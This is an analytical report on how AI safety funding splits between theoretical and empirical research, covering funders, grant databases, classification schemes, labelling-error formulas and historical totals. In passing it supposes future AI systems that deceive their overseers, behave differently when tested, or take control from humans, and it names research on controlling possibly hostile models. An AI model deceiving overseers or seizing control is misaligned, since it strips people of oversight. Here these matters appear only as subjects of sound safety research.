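# Measuring how AI safety funding divides between theoretical and empirical research

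## What is being measured, and who pays for it

Technical AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, or to detect when they do not. Policy work, advocacy and training programmes are separate activities, though they often draw on the same donors. Technical research is broadly either theoretical or empirical. Theoretical research mainly produces definitions, proofs, formal models or conceptual arguments, while empirical research produces experiments on AI systems or measurements of them.

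Funders and researchers often claim that money has moved from theory to experiments on existing models. Checking the claim means estimating the *theory share*, which is theoretical research as a fraction of all technical AI safety research. The share can be measured in money, people or papers, and the three results need not match.

### Three projects and what they consume

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of agency, optimisation, decision-making and abstraction, which its practitioners hope will help to align very capable AI. On Manifund, a website where researchers post proposals and donors fund them, Vanessa Kosoy describes her project as a mathematical theory of bounded agents, meaning decision-makers with limited time and memory for their calculations. Much of classical decision theory ignores these limits. Kosoy draws on computational learning theory (what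 an algorithm can learn, and from how much data), control theory and two branches of more abstract mathematics. If the project works, it will produce definitions and theorems. Such work requires salaries, office space and a lot of time, but very little computing power and no access to AI companies' models. The grants can be modest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which does this kind of theory.

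Interpretability is the study of the internal workings of trained models. Timaeus, a research group, studies how those workings develop during training. A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers inside it, and Timaeus looks for the moments when new structure forms. According to the 2023 shallow review, an index of active research agendas, these moments may leave traces that show researchers where the structure is and what it does, which would help them catch deceptive tendencies early. The group was partly inspired by singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, so it is also something of a borderline case between theoretical and empirical research. It needs salaries, computing power and a model's weights, ideally from many stages of training. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private, so outside groups tend to use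 openly released models. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Timaeus started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people who distribute other donors' money through the site. It later merged with Resolution, a new organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. One project, led by the researcher Owain Evans, tests for situational awareness, which means whether a model has information about what it is and about its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. The evaluator writes questions or tasks, puts them to several models and scores the answers. Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $408,971 to cover the project's salaries, office space and computing power, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the record, *AI Safety Support — Situational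 Awareness Research*. (The heading of the same record gives $444,000, probably because the funder revised the amount in September 2025.) Evaluators usually have to pay the company for each query to a released model, but they need the company's permission to test an unreleased one, and no grant record lists a price for that permission.

A theorist and an experimenter on the same salary do not cost the same. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, compares total expenses with wages in the tax returns of two organisations. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the best-known home of agent foundations, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which mostly runs experiments. Two organisations are a small sample, and the ratio includes offices, travel and events as well as computing power,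 so we cannot attribute the whole gap to experiments.

It is still enough to show the effect. Suppose a fraction *p* of researchers are theorists and an experimenter costs *k* times as much as a theorist. Theory's share of the money is *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)). With equal wages and the two ratios above, *k* is about 2.1. If half of all researchers were theorists, theory would get about 33% of the money; if a fifth were, it would get about 11%. These staffing levels are invented, but theory's share of the money is smaller than its share of researchers whenever an experimenter costs more than a theorist. The gap can also widen without anyone changing field. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes encouraging grantees to plan larger budgets for computing power and higher salaries.

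### Why people want the split

Gavin opens the shallow review by saying that nobody can improve an allocation of resources without knowing the current one. A funder considering its next grant wants to know whether a line of work already has plenty of money, but outsiders mostly cannot tell. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of funding opportunities, says that nobody outside a project can see whether it is fully funded or will run out of money within months.

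Researchers choosing what to work on have a similar question about how people are distributed across research areas. Gavin guessed, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a network's calculations piece by piece) probably had enough people by 2023, but granted that it was an excellent way into the field, with many ready-made projects. A newcomer who avoided interpretability because it had enough people would be relying on someone's count of how many already worked on it.

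Some critics suspect that funders pass over work they find hard to assess. A grantmaker can often see within months whether an experiment ran and what it found, but a new definition of agency may take years to prove useful, and few people can judge it in the meantime. If that discourages funders, theory gets less funding than it deserves. A low theory share would fit this suspicion but would not establish it, since the share could also be low because few theorists applied, or because funders considered theory carefully and thought it unpromising.

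### The payers and their records

The table draws mainly on Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest whose compilers last updated it on 1 November 2026.

| Payer | Where the money comes from | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | A grants database that lacks some very large grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn; Moskovitz too in 2026 | Most recommendations of each round, with recipient and amount |
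| Long-Term Future Fund (closed August 2026) | Open Philanthropy, direct donations, other institutions | A grants database that lacks roughly 120 grants |
| Governments | Taxes, sometimes pooled with private money | Calls for proposals and pool totals, not always each contributor's part |
| AI companies | Revenue and investors | Outside grants they announce; as a rule, not the cost of their own safety teams |
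| Investors | Private capital | Whatever the companies they back announce |
| Individual donors | Their own income or wealth | Gifts through open platforms such as Manifund; few others |

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder, and it finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications. Most estimates rely mainly on its database, so its gaps are a problem. Manifund could not find entries for the $160 million for Resolution, a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, or $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

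The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead organises rounds in which a dozen or so part-time evaluators estimate how much value each additional dollar would add at each applicant. Software combines their estimates into recommended sums, and the funder makes the final adjustments. Tallinn, a founder of Skype, has provided most of the money. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, also funded a round in the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), although Manifund calls the 2026 round the first with more than one funder.

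The Long-Term Future Fund mattered most to people working alone. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts its median AI safety grant at $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. The fund's managers stepped back in August 2026. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, they closed it because they believed donors had trusted them to use the money for the fund's purposes. EA Funds, its parent body, started the Transformative AI Fund in its place. EA Funds promises quarterly reports with totals that include confidential grants, but its public database will omit those grants. By November, the database listed no grants from the new fund.

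Governments fund research directly and through pools shared with other funders. The US National Science Foundation put $20 million into an AI safety programme over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences (Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation), but the amount each contributed is not public. Some support is in kind. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

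AI companies mostly pay for safety research by employing the researchers. Investors also provide money. The London start-up Conjecture, for example, had raised $25 million in venture capital by the time of the Overview's count. But investors buy a share of the whole company, so the amount raised is not a measure of what the company spends on safety. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, falls between company and philanthropist. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, and by November it had not published the list of grants.

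Individual donors range from Elon Musk, who gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, to people who give a share of an ordinary salary. Many of these smaller donors used pooled funds, two of which are closing: the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund of Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports how the closures affect the organization's recommendations to smaller donors.

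Adding up what each funder gave can count the same dollar more than once. In 2022 about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, so those grants should be subtracted from one of the two funders' totals, as the Overview does. When it closed, the fund sent most of its remaining money to Lightcone Commons, a new grant round that also takes money from Tallinn and Moskovitz. One of Moskovitz's dollars could therefore be counted three times, as a grant to the Long-Term Future Fund, as that fund's contribution to Lightcone Commons, and as a grant to a researcher.

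Company and philanthropic money also mix. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn as supporters of the AI Safety Fund. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research organisation FAR.AI thanks that fund, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as separate supporters.

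Manifund also runs Trace, a public database that gathers many of these records. Its compilers use AI for most of the sorting by cause, warn that the labels may be wrong, and enter their own guesses for funders that do not report.

### Four things that people call funding

"Funding" can mean money promised, money paid, people employed or work produced.

Promises are the easiest to find, because funders announce them. Coefficient Giving reports its yearly totals as sums committed, and a commitment may run for several years. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety "over three to seven years", which could mean anywhere from €7 million to €17 million a year. Funders also don't keep some promises. The FTX Future Fund announced grants through much of 2022 and collapsed with its parent company that November, so the Overview's figure of $32 million for February to August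 may include money that was never paid.

The 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund shows how much can hang on the distinction. The fund recommended $34.33 million. At the announcement it had already paid out $6.15 million of that, in quick advances that it calls Speculation Grants. Another $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only as other donors give. The conditions fell unevenly on individual recipients:

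| Recipient | Recommended | Conditional on matching | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (agent foundations) | $140,000 | none | $140,000 |
| Timaeus (interpretability) | $276,000 | $206,000 | $70,000 |
| METR (evaluations) | $548,000 | $428,000 | $120,000 |

The evaluations group got almost four times as much as the theorists by the headline figures, but the theorists got the most if only unconditional money is counted. Three grants are too few to represent the whole field, and the matching donors may well have contributed. Even so, anyone compiling funding totals has to decide whether to use the headline figures or count only unconditional money.

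Payments are harder to track than awards. They appear in tax returns and annual accounts, usually long after the announcement, while a grant record tends to put the whole sum on one date. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists a grant of $28,675,000 from Open Philanthropy under September 2025. The grant covers three years, or about $9.6 million a year if FAR.AI spends it evenly. It pays for a larger technical team, a fellowship programme and a governance team, with no stated amount for each, so even a perfect payment record would not show how much went to the technical team.

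The usual unit for people is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work for a year or the same amount of work split among part-timers. Headcounts and budgets for the same group can be hard to reconcile. Gavin's review lists 10 FTEs and $145,000 for Timaeus. That is $14,500 per FTE, too little for a full-time salary, so presumably some people had other income or the two numbers cover different periods. EleutherAI, an open research collective, had about 12 FTEs on interpretability and perhaps 50 part-time volunteers, whose work no grant paid for. The review lists the whole of Redwood Research's $5.3 million under two separate agendas, so adding up the figures would count it twice.

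Work produced means papers, posts, proofs, software and test results. It appears some time after the funding, and its units vary widely in size. An evaluations team can publish one paper per batch of models, while a theorist may spend years on a single result. Some work is never made public. The review lists Apollo Research, an evaluations company, among the groups doing ambitious interpretability, and marks its contribution "private work".

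## How research is sorted into theoretical and empirical

Every measure of theory's share of funding depends on how someone decides which work is theoretical. The simplest rule is to sort work by its main product, such as a proof or an experiment. Most existing classifications use other criteria, such as how people expect to use the results or which part of an AI system the researchers examine, and translating between classifications is often hard.

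### Official research statistics

Governments have surveyed spending on research for decades, so their statistics are an obvious place to look. The internationally recognised guide for these surveys is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), from an organisation of mostly rich countries. It divides research and development into three types:

- Basic research is work to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, with no particular application in view.
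- Applied research is work to gain new knowledge for a specific practical purpose.
- Experimental development is work that uses existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes.

The OECD sorts research mainly by the expected use of the results, and its definition of basic research begins "experimental or theoretical work". Basic research therefore includes experiments, such as using a scanning tunnelling microscope to study how electrons move through graphene. The OECD counts it as applied research when economists investigate the properties of an auction mechanism that might help a government sell radio spectrum, although they may need only pen and paper. Even "experimental development" may not involve an experiment, since one of the OECD's examples is a telecommunications authority working out how to run such an auction.

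In AI safety, agent foundations would probably count as what the OECD calls oriented basic research, which has no specific use in view but is expected to produce knowledge for solving present or future problems. A lot of interpretability would too, since researchers can study a network's internals without planning a particular use. A proof that one specific method of supervising AI works would be applied research. So any growth in official figures for basic research on AI safety could consist entirely of experiments.

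The OECD also classifies research by field, but the fields do not separate theoretical from empirical work either. A project in agent foundations could go under mathematics, computer science or philosophy, and computer science would include both a theorem about algorithms and a test of a chatbot. AI safety has no heading of its own, so the official categories do not provide a total for AI safety funding.

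### Four labels for research agendas

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) comes closer. This third yearly edition covers about 70 research agendas. An agenda is a body of work with shared aims or methods, and it may involve several organisations. The compilers label agendas by the broad kind of work involved, and some agendas have two labels.

| Label | What the researchers do | Example in the review |
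|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Change a system repeatedly and see whether its outputs improve | Control: ways to get useful work safely from a model that may be hostile (also labelled behavioural) |
| Behavioural | Study how outputs depend on inputs | Red-teaming: attacking models to find their failures |
| Cognitive | Study the algorithms inside a system | Developmental interpretability, the agenda of Timaeus |
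| Maths/philosophy | Provide concepts for the other approaches | Formal models of when future AI systems would seek power |

Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives false answers. An engineer might retrain it to give fewer. Someone taking the behavioural approach would vary the questions to see which produce false answers, while someone taking the cognitive approach would look inside the network for the calculation that produces them. A philosopher might ask what separates a lie from a mistake for a chatbot, and whether the difference can be defined precisely.

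Engineering and behavioural work is mostly empirical, and maths/philosophy is theoretical. "Cognitive" work is harder to classify because the label describes what researchers study, while the division into theoretical and empirical concerns how they study it. Arb Research took the labels from Richard Ngo, whose *Defining alignment research* (2024) uses the categories engineering, behaviourist science and cognitivist science to help distinguish alignment research from work that makes AI more capable. He borrowed the names of the two sciences from psychology, where behaviourists described patterns of behaviour and cognitivists studied the mental processes behind them. His cognitivist category contains both mechanistic interpretability, which consists largely of experiments on trained networks, and agent foundations, which has almost no experiments, because both are about how a mind or an algorithm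 works.

Arb Research's extra label, maths/philosophy, only partly fixes this. The review's "Theory" section includes an agenda on tiling agents, a problem about whether an AI system that modifies itself will keep its goals. The work is almost all theoretical, but its label is "cognitivist science". The review's website, also called *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), gives pragmatic interpretability the label "cognitive" too, although its researchers use simple tools to solve concrete problems in existing models. A count of theoretical work that used only the maths/philosophy label would therefore miss the tiling agents agenda, and adding everything labelled cognitive would bring in a lot of experiments.

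Ngo calls the placement of each subfield "inherently subjective". A reviewer of his essay proposed additional scales, including one from vague to precise. This scale would separate a theorem from an informal argument, though both are theoretical. The reviewer points out that scaling laws (formulas relating a model's performance to its size and training) can also be precise, although they come from experiments. *AI risk intro 2*, an introduction to the field, describes a spectrum from very theoretical to very empirical work, which is probably more accurate than two categories. However, it prefers to group approaches by why researchers expect them to help.

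The labels are also hard to use for measuring change over time. They go back at least to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), which labels evaluations "behavioural". But Arb Research split and merged many agendas for the 2025 edition and describes the new list as specific to that year. Unless somebody relabelled the older work to match, a difference between the two years could come from the changes to the agendas.

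### Four hard cases

The review's sections and its approach labels can be compared on four pieces of work that lie near the line.

| Work | Section of the review | Approach label |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations (Alignment Research Center) | Theory | Cognitive and maths/philosophy |
| Developmental interpretability (Timaeus) | Interpretability | Cognitivist science |
| Debate (UK AI Security Institute and others) | Make AI solve it | Engineering and cognitive |
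| Guaranteed-safe AI (several groups) | Safety by construction | Cognitive and engineering |

The Alignment Research Center wants to predict rare bad behaviour in neural networks without having to observe it. Researchers usually estimate how often a network does something by sampling, which means running it on many inputs and counting. If the behaviour occurs once in a billion inputs, a million runs will almost certainly miss it. The Center's researchers are trying to define a kind of explanation, based on the network's structure, that would let them calculate the probability. According to Arb Research, they are currently aiming for predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. The papers on Arb's list are mainly about principles, conjectures and methods of estimation, so the work is theoretical if classified by its main product. The agenda would become empirical, with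 the same aim, if the researchers came to spend most of their time running such methods on real networks and comparing the results with sampling.

Timaeus is hard to classify because its theory and experiments depend on each other. Singular learning theory is about models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, which is normal for neural networks. Mathematicians can prove general results about such models, and Timaeus uses the theory to decide what to measure during training and how to measure it. Arb's list for this agenda includes *Programs as Singularities*, which sounds like pure mathematics, and a study of temporary structures in small networks that learn linear regression. Someone counting papers could reasonably put these on opposite sides, but someone counting grants has to choose one side for the whole group or split the money. "Empirical" is probably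 the better single label, because the group mostly uses the theory to study trained networks.

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge decides who is right. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, is relevant because the debaters can do far more computation than the judge can check. In theoretical work, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute try to prove that a method of this kind will meet its specification in the limit, given enough training time, network capacity and good human data. Other researchers do empirical work, testing whether debates help judges reach correct answers.

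Arb Research has a separate agenda for the proofs, "asymptotic guarantees", in its Theory section, but the two kinds of work still overlap. Marie Buhl and colleagues have sketched how debate could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. Their paper appears under asymptotic guarantees, under debate, and under a third agenda about using existing models to align later ones. Adding up the agendas would count the paper three times, once as theory and twice as something else. Arb allows such overlaps on purpose to help readers find work, but anyone using the list to calculate shares would have to remove the duplicates first.

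Guaranteed-safe AI is hard to sort by product. Its researchers want AI systems whose outputs, such as computer code, come with a quantitative guarantee that they satisfy a formal safety specification. If every proof counts as theoretical, this is theoretical research. But a proof that one program meets its specification is more like an inspection certificate than a general result, and the researchers plan to have software produce it. The five outputs that Arb lists include two benchmarks, which are empirical, and a set of software tools, which are neither theoretical nor empirical in any obvious way. Tools could be counted with the research they support or put in a third category, but with a third category the theoretical and empirical shares would no longer add up to 100%.

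### Between mathematics and science

Even agent foundations, which looks theoretical, is hard for its own practitioners to classify. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes it as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. A mathematician can derive theorems from axioms without caring whether they describe anything real, but Altair does care, because he is trying to understand agents, which are real. A scientist would normally test a theory against observations, but Altair cannot think of an experiment that would help. The very powerful agents that concern him do not exist yet, and he thinks existing models do not show the behaviour he wants to explain. He compares his work to the early theory of computation, which Alan Turing developed by thinking about computing rather than by running experiments.

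One commenter objected that researchers use experiments to find out whether their mathematics describes anything. The commenter argued that people and current AI models are both somewhat agentic, so a theory of agency should make predictions about them, and that computation may be unusually easy to formalise. Another commenter replied that many important ideas, including relativity and information theory, began with philosophical or mathematical thinking, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* (2025), a response to Altair, concludes from the comments that the question is not well settled.

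A classifier can still call Altair's present work theoretical, because it produces definitions and theorems, whatever their value. The dispute matters more for trends. If researchers in agent foundations accepted the objection and began testing their ideas on language models, the theory share would fall, even though the same people would be working on the same problem with the same money. A falling theory share therefore does not by itself show that funders have abandoned an agenda.

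### What belongs in the total

The theory share also depends on how much work counts as technical AI safety research. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue that people use "AI alignment" for at least three different ideals. It can mean that a system reliably does the tasks its developers intend, that it does not worsen harmful social trends where people use it, or that a very capable future system does not pursue goals that lead it to take control from humans. These ideals can conflict. For example, giving a chatbot better information might benefit society by stopping it from spreading falsehoods, but might also make a future system better at deceiving its overseers.

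The share of funding that goes to theory depends on which work counts as safety research. If, in a hypothetical case, donors spend $10 million on preventing AI takeover and $2 million of it goes to theory, the theory share is 20%. Including another $10 million for experiments that make chatbots follow instructions better lowers the share to 10%, although spending on theory is unchanged. The same problem affects real estimates. Arb Research includes the company teams that improve models' behaviour after their initial training, an area where it estimates more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". It leaves out tests of general capabilities, which many other people would count as evaluations and which would add to the empirical side.

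Jha and colleagues consider the objection that a claim about competing priorities needs quantitative evidence, such as research trends, citation counts or surveys. They reply that researchers have to understand the different concepts before they can tell whether a count measures them. Their example is a citation analysis by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite work from their own field. This is evidence of two communities, but it cannot show whether their aims conflict.

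The reply is right about conflicts between aims, but it would be too strong as a rule for measuring funding, because someone counting grants does not have to settle what alignment means. They can state which meaning they used, or give a total for each meaning so that readers can see how much the theory share changes.

### Grants without a project

The OECD recommends sorting research by type at the project level, because the same staff may do several types. But a general support grant lets the recipient decide how to spend the money, so it does not specify a project to sort.

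Imagine $10 million of grants for technical AI safety research. Evaluations receive $6 million and theory $1 million. The other $3 million is general support for a group in which one researcher in six is a theorist. There are at least four ways to treat it:

| Rule for the general support | Counted as theory | Total | Theory share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | $1 million | $7 million | 14% |
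| Use the group's main label, empirical | $1 million | $10 million | 10% |
| Divide it in proportion to staff | $1.5 million | $10 million | 15% |
| Count all of it if the group does any theory | $4 million | $10 million | 40% |

Dividing general support in proportion to staff is usually the most sensible method, but it assumes that theorists and experimenters cost the same. If an experimenter costs about twice as much, as the tax returns of MIRI and Redwood Research suggest, theory receives about $0.27 million of the general support rather than $0.5 million, and its overall share is about 13%. Staff lists are not always public, so the classifier may have to guess.

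Leaving out general support gives an accurate result only if the group divides that money in roughly the same way as project grants are divided. It may well not, because when other donors pay for a group's experiments, the group can spend its general support on theory that nobody else wants to fund. Using the group's main label instead leaves theorists in mostly empirical groups out of the count.

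The rule that counts any theory overstates the theoretical share, though it could be used to measure how much money goes to organisations that do some theory. It is also unstable, because the measured share would drop from 40% to 10% if the group's last theorist left. Even the milder rules can produce a false trend if funders move from project grants to general support, so yearly figures should all use the same rule.

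### Labelling errors when theory is rare

Suppose everyone agrees on the definitions and every grant has a correct label. People or software reading thousands of short grant descriptions will still make mistakes. Two numbers describe how often:

- Sensitivity is the fraction of theoretical work that the labeller correctly calls theoretical.
- Specificity is the fraction of empirical work that the labeller correctly calls empirical.

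If the true theory share is *s*, then

observed share = *s* × sensitivity + (1 − *s*) × (1 − specificity).

The formula adds the theoretical work that the labeller identified correctly to the empirical work that the labeller mistook for theory. Suppose the true share is 3%, the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity is 97%. Out of 1,000 grants of equal size, 30 are theoretical, and the labeller finds 24 of them. The other 970 are empirical, and the labeller wrongly calls about 29 of them theoretical. The observed share is therefore 5.3%, nearly twice the true one, and more than half of the grants labelled theoretical are empirical.

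A specificity of 97% sounds good, but there is so much empirical work that even a small fraction of it can outnumber the real theory. With the same labeller, the error changes direction as theory becomes more common:

| True theory share | Observed theory share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10.7% |
| 30% | 26.1% |

The observed share cannot fall below 3%, even if all theoretical research stops. A real fall from 10% to 3%, a loss of more than two thirds, would look like a fall of about half. Errors like these would therefore hide part of a move away from theory, as long as the labeller stayed equally accurate. Switching partway through to a labeller with lower specificity could make theory appear to grow when it had not.

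Anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards:

*s* = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when they know how often the test gives wrong results. When theory is rare, a small error in the specificity estimate changes the corrected figure a lot. An observed share of 5.3% becomes 1.7% if specificity is 96%, 3% if it is 97%, and 4.2% if it is 98%. Measuring specificity to within a percentage point, with 95% confidence, would require carefully rechecking about 1,100 pieces of empirical work, which is more than the roughly 800 links in all of Arb Research's 2025 review.

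When the formula is applied to funding, its error rates need to be weighted by dollars, because mislabeling one large grant can distort the estimate more than mislabeling dozens of small ones. It makes sense to check the largest grants by hand first.

### Whether two people would agree

Sensitivity and specificity assume that each piece of work has a correct label, but informed people may disagree about how to label Timaeus or guaranteed-safe AI. Having two people label the same items independently can measure this disagreement.

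The percentage of matching labels is misleading when theory is rare, because two people who called almost everything empirical would agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the labels would match if each person assigned their usual proportion of each label at random. Kappa is 1 when the two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. For example, two people might each label five of 100 grants theoretical, with only two of those grants in common. They would agree on those two and on the 92 that both call empirical, so their agreement would be 94%. Chance agreement would be 90.5%, which makes kappa only 0.37. If each had called half the grants theoretical, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88.

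A low kappa means that the theory share depends heavily on who did the labelling, and more data would not fix this. A high kappa does not prove that the labels are right, because two people with the same misleading instructions can make the same mistakes.

Arb Research describes its methods in some detail but gives no kappa or other measure of agreement. Its team divided up the agendas, spent about two hours on each entry and describes the approach labels as its best guess. It then asked ten friends in AI safety to review the draft and 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the areas they knew. Such readers can catch mistakes, but they were checking existing labels rather than choosing their own independently. They also missed some mistakes. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work is in the review, reported that the links to three of the company's outputs were correct but the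 titles did not exist, and suspected that a language model had invented them. Arb had used language models to make a first assignment of papers to agendas, though its team went through the results by hand.

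## What philanthropic grant records show

Grants are the best-documented form of AI safety funding. Several people have tried to add them up, but they counted different organisations and kinds of work, so their totals do not form a single series.

### Budgets from 2014 to 2017

In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Seb Farquhar estimated spending by organisation rather than by grant. He listed organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, the risk that AI far more capable than people causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Where an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, he used its mix of projects to estimate the proportion.

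| Year | Estimated spending on AI safety |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.28 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million |

These totals include strategy, outreach and training as well as technical research. Farquhar made the 2017 forecast that February and called it "a very loose guess". *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* later cited his study for a 2017 total of about $9 million, which is lower than the study's forecast.

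In 2014 almost all AI safety funding was split roughly equally between two organisations. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford mostly studied what it called macrostrategy, broad questions about humanity's long-term future, and did a little technical work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a technical agenda that put little emphasis on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. So technical AI safety research in 2014 was probably almost all theoretical.

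By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes. MIRI was still the largest research group, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, as much as the whole field had spent two years earlier. But its share of all AI safety spending had fallen from about half to 27%. The Future of Life Institute had begun funding a variety of academic projects, and Google DeepMind had built a safety team equivalent to three or four full-time researchers, most of whom arrived near the end of the year.

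This is an early sign of the shift that people describe, but theory did not lose money. MIRI's budget roughly doubled while its share nearly halved. The theory share may have fallen less than MIRI's, since some of the new academic grants could have gone to theorists. The cost per researcher also matters. Farquhar assumed that a researcher at an AI company cost $300,000 a year, including computing power. He estimated that someone who moved to a company from a lightly funded non-profit could cost about ten times as much as before, and several researchers had made that move.

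### Adding up the grant databases

The Overview uses grants instead of budgets. It combines the main funders' databases and counts grants for reducing risks from advanced AI, leaving out work on matters such as privacy and fairness. By this count, Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 12% of all its giving. In 2023 it gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4.3 million, totaling about $80 million. Across all the funders in the count, giving rose by an average of about $13 million a year.

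For earlier years, the Overview quotes other people's estimates. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours put spending in 2019 at about $40 million, and the philosopher Toby Ord put spending in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. By these estimates, spending could have risen by about a quarter or fallen by about three quarters between the two years.

A single gift can change funding totals a lot. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received $665 million in cryptocurrency, nearly twice what Open Philanthropy had ever given to AI safety. The Overview leaves this gift out of its yearly series but includes a cryptocurrency gift of about $15 million to MIRI, which a count based only on grantmakers' databases would miss because the donor was anonymous.

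The Overview sorts the money by funder, not by type of research. Open Philanthropy's mean AI safety grant was $1.67 million, more than six times its $257,000 median. Dividing its $336 million total by the mean gives about 200 grants. Half of them were no larger than the median, so the smaller hundred came to at most about $26 million, less than 8% of the total. Someone sorting the grants by type of research could therefore cover at least 92% of the money by carefully reading the hundred largest.

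The Survival and Flourishing Fund's median grant is $100,000 and its mean is $274,000. The same calculation gives about 190 grants, with the smaller half holding at most 18% of the money. Small grants matter more there, and they matter most at the Long-Term Future Fund. If theorists often work alone on small grants, theory will make up a larger share of grants than of dollars.

Records of the largest grants do not always show what the money paid for. The Overview lists five of Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants as examples, totaling $14.2 million. Three of them, worth $11.4 million, are general support for the forecasting group Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI. Only one of the five, $2.6 million for interpretability at EleutherAI, names a kind of research in its title. Of all the Overview's example grants, the only one with "theory" in its title is the FTX Future Fund's $1.5 million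 for Lionel Levine at Cornell University to work on alignment theory, which was about 5% of the Future Fund's $32 million.

### Evaluations in 2024

The best-known figure for the split comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, written in late 2024. The analysis, which took a few hours, covered the grants that Open Philanthropy's database files under risks from advanced AI, excluding those for policy. It sorted the grants by focus, then grouped them into five clusters: empirical, theory, forecasting and evaluating, fieldbuilding, and other. Most of the labels are based only on the grant's name, and the author warns that some are wrong.

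The analysis found $28 million of technical grants so far in 2024, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Most of those grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Grants for everything else had fallen steeply:

| Year | Technical grants other than evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
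| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

The fall from 2022 to 2024 is 83%, but the 2024 figure is a projection. About $9 million of the $28 million was for work other than evaluations, so the author seems to have scaled up roughly ten months of records to a full year.

"Everything else" included interpretability, robustness (making models harder to fool or break) and fieldbuilding (training and other ways of bringing people into the field). Most of that work is not theory, so the fall in this category is not clear evidence that money left theory, though people sometimes cite it as such. Theory received less than $9 million in the part of 2024 that the analysis covers, and probably much less, since several other kinds of work shared the same sum. These totals do not show whether funding for theory fell faster or more slowly than funding for interpretability.

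The analysis also divides grants into "direct" work, which tries to make systems safer today, and "investment", which might pay off later. It counts theory, interpretability and attempts to control models as direct work, and evaluations as investment. The author feared that evaluations would give people a good understanding of dangerous systems without preventing anyone from building them. An interpretability researcher could raise this concern as easily as a theorist.

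Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, later gave different figures for the same year. He reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that the organisation had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research, including roughly $25 million for benchmarks of what AI agents can do.

| | Database count | Berger's account | Database count as a fraction of Berger's |
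|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and benchmarks | $19 million | $25 million | 76% |
| Other technical work | $9 million | $25 million | 36% |
| Total | $28 million | $50 million | 56% |
| Share for evaluations | 68% | 50% | |

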